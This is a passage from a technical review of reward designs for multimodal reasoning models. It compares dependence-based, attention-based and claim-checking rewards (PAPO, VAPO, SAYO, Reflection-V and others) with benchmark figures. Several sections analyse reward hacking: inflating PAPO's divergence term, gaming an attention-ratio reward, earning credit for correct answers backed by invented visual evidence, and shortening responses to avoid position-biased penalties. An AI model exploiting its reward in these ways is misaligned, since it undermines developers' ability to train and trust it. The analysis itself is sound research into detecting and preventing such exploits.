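A useful control would be to train VPPO or PIVOT with images from other problems and compare it with DAPO trained the same way. If the method still outperformed DAPO, its advantage wouldn't come from learning to read the image that belongs to each problem. Blank images wouldn't work as well, because hiding part of a blank image removes no information and would leave the dependence scores with almost nothing to measure.

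### PAPO: maximising dependence directly

VPPO and PIVOT use dependence to decide which words get credit. PAPO, the method in Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, makes dependence part of the objective. It adds the dependence score, typically measured with 60% of the patches hidden, to the objective of GRPO or DAPO:

objective = GRPO objective + γ · KL( π(· | I) ‖ π(· | I_mask) )

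where I is the full image, I_mask the masked copy and γ the weight of the new term. It applies to every token, whether or not the word is about the image.

However, a model can increase this score without getting better at reading the image, by getting worse at guessing when the image is masked. Suppose again that the vocabulary contains only "white" and "grey", and that the cap is white.

| Probability of "white", full image | Probability of "white", masked image | Divergence |
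|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 3.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 7.96 |

The model recognises the cap equally well in all three rows. Each further hundredfold reduction in the masked probability adds about 4.1 to the divergence, so this term has no maximum, unlike an accuracy reward, which cannot exceed 1.

The formula Wang and colleagues print for estimating the divergence may make this worse. It is r − ln r − 1, where r is the word's probability with the full image divided by its probability with the masked one. The usual estimate uses 1/r in place of r. If a word is 100 times as likely with the full image as with the masked one, the usual estimate gives 3.6 and the printed formula gives 94.4. Their code may use a different formula.

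Training collapses if the weight γ is too large. With γ at 0.02, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 49.92%, up from 47.92% with GRPO, but at 0.04 it collapsed to 34.38%. The 7-billion-parameter model collapsed even at 0.02, and training collapsed sooner when the whole image was hidden. Collapsed models put unrelated words into their reasoning. Shortly before a collapse, more tokens hit PPO's clipping limit, and the entropy of the predictions rose for both the full and the masked image.

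Wang and colleagues also report that the divergence drops sharply during the collapse, which is odd if the model is exploiting it. Perhaps the model ends up writing nonsense with or without the image, so its two predictions become similar again. The reported value could also be the loss, which has the opposite sign.

To prevent collapse, they add an entropy penalty like the one used with VPPO, but apply it to both predictions. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model with γ at 0.02:

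| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.78% |
| PAPO with a stronger KL penalty | 60.42% |
| PAPO with an entropy penalty, full image only | 61.12% |
| PAPO with both entropy penalties | 61.66% |

An entropy penalty on the masked prediction alone only delayed the collapse. Keeping the normal predictions in order seems to be what matters most.

The entropy penalties don't limit the divergence, though. In the last row of the cap example, the masked prediction is almost certain to be "grey", so its entropy is close to zero while the divergence is at its largest. The penalties discourage noise but not confident wrong guesses about the masked image. This may be why they didn't prevent the run with γ at 0.04 from failing.

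PAPO's gains are larger on tests that need the image. On four such tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 54.11% with GRPO to 59.37% with PAPO. Most of that gain came from the object-counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.94% to 89.81%. The average gain on the other three tests was 1.7 points. DAPO without PAPO's term reached 90.05% on the counting test, so a model can learn to count objects without a reward for depending on the image.

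Wang and colleagues also sorted 200 errors from a GRPO model by hand. They attributed 67% to perception, and found 30.5% fewer perception errors with PAPO. This is more direct evidence than accuracy. But PAPO's extra term would also favour a misreading, such as the "70" on the gauge, if the model stops giving that answer when the gauge is hidden.

### Rewarding attention to the image

Reasoning models may neglect the image, so Tian and colleagues tried adding a reward for the share of attention that goes to it. They compared this with their main method, VAPO, which rewards the model for judging claims correctly.

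For VAPO, GPT-5 writes true and false claims about each training image without seeing the question. During training, software cuts the model's reasoning at 20 random points and asks the model at each one whether a claim is true. The score gives more weight to later points because perception is weakest there, and the last point counts about 4.5 times as much as the first. Only responses with a correct answer receive the score, because otherwise the model could earn it with very short reasoning.

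| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVerse | Geometry3K | HallusionBench | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.2% | 47.3% | 53.2% | 51.6% |
| With attention reward | 47.6% | 46.4% | 54.8% | 51.8% |
| With claim reward (VAPO) | 53.3% | 51.3% | 57.4% | 56.0% |

The attention reward made almost no difference on average and slightly lowered both geometry scores. Tian and colleagues suggest that more attention isn't always better and that attention doesn't show whether the model uses what it attends to. The claim reward worked much better, and extra training data doesn't seem to be the reason. In a smaller experiment, adding the claims as ordinary questions raised the average only from 49.0% to 49.3%, while using them the way VAPO does raised it to 51.0%.

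VAPO tests what the model can see partway through its reasoning, without checking what it has already written. A response could mention a racket that isn't in the image and still earn the full reward if the model then judges claims about the cap and the bench correctly.

Other researchers got better results with narrower attention rewards. Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, present SAYO, which rewards attention to the part of the image that matters for the question. Annotated boxes mark that part in the training images. SAYO looks only at the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, where the model is least sure what to write, and computes

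r = tanh( log(a / v) )

where a is the average attention to each image token inside the box and v is the average over the whole image. If the box gets twice the average attention, r is 0.6. If it gets exactly the average, r is 0. The formula can't exceed 1, so the model can't raise it forever as it can PAPO's term.

| Reward, besides correct format | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.64% | 50.49% |
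| Correct answers | 60.92% | 53.32% |
| Attention at all tokens | 60.51% | 52.72% |
| Attention at high-entropy tokens | 63.96% | 53.77% |
| Correct answers and attention at high-entropy tokens | 64.27% | 54.10% |

The attention reward improved accuracy even without any reward for correct answers. It beat the accuracy reward by 3 points for Qwen, but by less than half a point for InternVL. The choice of tokens also mattered much more for Qwen than for InternVL. Ou and colleagues' main results give 65.70% for what appears to be the same Qwen model that scores 63.96% here, so differences of a point or two may not be meaningful.

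In a small test of 100 questions, they also reduced an untrained model's attention to the relevant region. Accuracy fell from 14% to 10% when they cut attention to a tenth of its normal level, and to 3% when they removed it. This shows that the model needs some attention to the region, but not that increasing attention above its normal level would help.

Jian and colleagues trained their model, Reflection-V, with a reward for sustained attention to the image. The reward, given only for correct answers, is the average attention to the image in the second half of a response divided by that in the first half. Removing it lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks at both model sizes, by about 1.2 points on average. The reward also raised accuracy in every case, though by less, in models that hadn't first been trained on examples in which a language model repeatedly consults a vision-language model.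 Those examples raised accuracy more than the attention reward did.

This consistency suggests a real effect, but the reward is easy to exploit. Suppose attention to the image averages 0.20 in the first half of a response and 0.05 in the second, giving a reward of 0.25. If the model cuts its early attention to 0.10, the reward doubles to 0.5 even though the model attends to the image less. A shorter response would also raise the reward, because attention falls less over fewer tokens.

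*Faithful-MR1* (2026) comes closest to combining attention with the dependence scores of VPPO. The method hides the annotated region of the image and finds the tokens whose predictions change most. A correct response earns a bonus if those tokens attend to the image more than twice as much as the others. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.3%, compared with 47.9% for GRPO and 49.5% for VPPO on the same data. On HallusionBench it scored 69.8%, above GRPO's 69.3% but below VPPO's 70.8%. An earlier supervised stage had also trained the model to attend to the annotated regions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the bonus contributed.

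| Attention reward | Correct answer needed? | Region labels needed? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues: whole image | yes, as in VAPO | no | 0.2 points over GRPO |
| SAYO: relevant region, uncertain tokens | no | yes | 3.0 (Qwen) and 0.5 (InternVL) over an accuracy reward |
| Reflection-V: late against early attention | yes | no | about 1.2 over the same training without it |
| *Faithful-MR1*: image-dependent tokens against others | yes | yes | 3.4 over GRPO, including the supervised stage |

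The larger gains come from the two methods that use the location of the relevant evidence. That information may matter more than the attention reward. SAYO's reward also doesn't prevent misreadings, since a model can attend closely to the gauge and still write "70".

Some of these methods pick out particular tokens, but none gives those tokens their own credit. The software only adds the attention score to the reward for the whole response.

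### Correct answers with invented evidence

Reward hacking in these systems can be as simple as inventing visual evidence for a correct answer, like the racket in the answer about the cap. Yao, Wang and colleagues include this among the problems they examine in their July 2026 study of multimodal reward hacking, mentioned earlier in connection with Perceval.

Training on blank images is the purest case, because the image shows nothing. If the model describes a triangle with a right angle at B and then answers correctly, it must have invented or inferred the triangle, and GRPO reinforces the description along with the algebra. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, such training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on blank-image problems from 9.7% to 14.1%, and the smaller model's from 7.6% to 10.4%. The larger model, which had more lucky successes to learn from, gained more.

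Ordinary GRPO improved accuracy on blank images about as much, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models learned general reasoning rather than a particular skill at inventing visual details. The harm comes from errors that training fails to correct. The three grey-image models from Ye, Jiang and colleagues each failed on between 45 and 51 pairs of plots that the original model had solved, mostly the same pairs. All three gave a wrong answer in 40 cases, and the same wrong answer in 39 of them. Models trained on real images often gave those same wrong answers, so the errors don't seem to come from any particular training images.

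How often a response with invented evidence earns the accuracy reward depends largely on the questions. In the coordinate plots, the original model had only a 0.3% chance of answering correctly without the image, so such responses almost never earned the reward. When captions in the prompt made the image unnecessary again, the model learned much less about finding points. Choosing questions that a model can't answer without the image is a simple defence that doesn't need a detector. But it works only for evidence that the answer depends on, so it wouldn't discourage the model from mentioning the racket.

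Giving an attention or perception bonus only for correct answers doesn't solve this either. The model can no longer earn the bonus with useless responses, but it can still earn it with a correct answer that mentions a racket that isn't in the image.

The training curve won't show the problem, just as Perceval's steady flag rate couldn't rule it out. In the plot experiments, the reward passed 97% by step 13, but accuracy on new plots kept improving until step 75. The run with captions reached the same reward, but its accuracy on new plots stayed far lower.

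### When a score mostly measures position

Another weakness of internal signals is that many change steadily over the course of a response. Attention to the image and visual dependence both fall as the text gets longer. Errors aren't spread evenly either. In Rohrbach and colleagues' short captions, invented objects tended to come late, and in the longer captions that Hu and colleagues studied, contradictions were most common in the middle. A signal can therefore predict errors fairly well just by reflecting how far along the text is. An October 2026 test of internal hallucination signals found that a word's position was a strong baseline.

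Suppose 2% of the words in the first half of a response are wrong and 8% in the second half. A score based only on which half a word is in would have an AUROC of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. It would look like a modestly useful detector even though it gives every word in the same half the same value. A token-level reward needs to distinguish between words within a half, such as "racket" and "bench".

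Using such a score as a training weight would make a word's credit depend on its position. Suppose attention falls linearly to a quarter of its initial level by the end of the response, and the software scales it into weights that average 1. The first word gets a weight of 1.6 and the last gets 0.4. If the response fails, a true word at the beginning is penalised four times as heavily as an invented one at the end. Training would have the least effect on the words for which the model depends least on the image.

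The effect would be stronger with a filter. If VPPO's dependence score reflected only position, keeping the top 40% of tokens would mean training on only the first 40% of every response. Real dependence scores also vary from word to word, so VPPO doesn't exclude all later tokens, but it may still select more tokens from the beginning.

The reverse approach, penalising words with a high estimated risk of hallucination, could shorten responses. If the estimated risk rises with position, each additional sentence receives a larger penalty than the one before, even if it is true, and the model can avoid these penalties by stopping early. Stopping early would also lower CHAIR in captions where errors come late.

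Developers could test for this by comparing only words at similar positions, or by checking whether a signal still predicts errors after controlling for position. They could also remove the position trend before using the score. PIVOT does this for part of its score, but it fits only a straight line, while errors in long captions rise and then fall. A better test would be to train with the same weights shuffled among words at similar positions. If accuracy stayed the same, the weights' effect would come from position rather than visual support.
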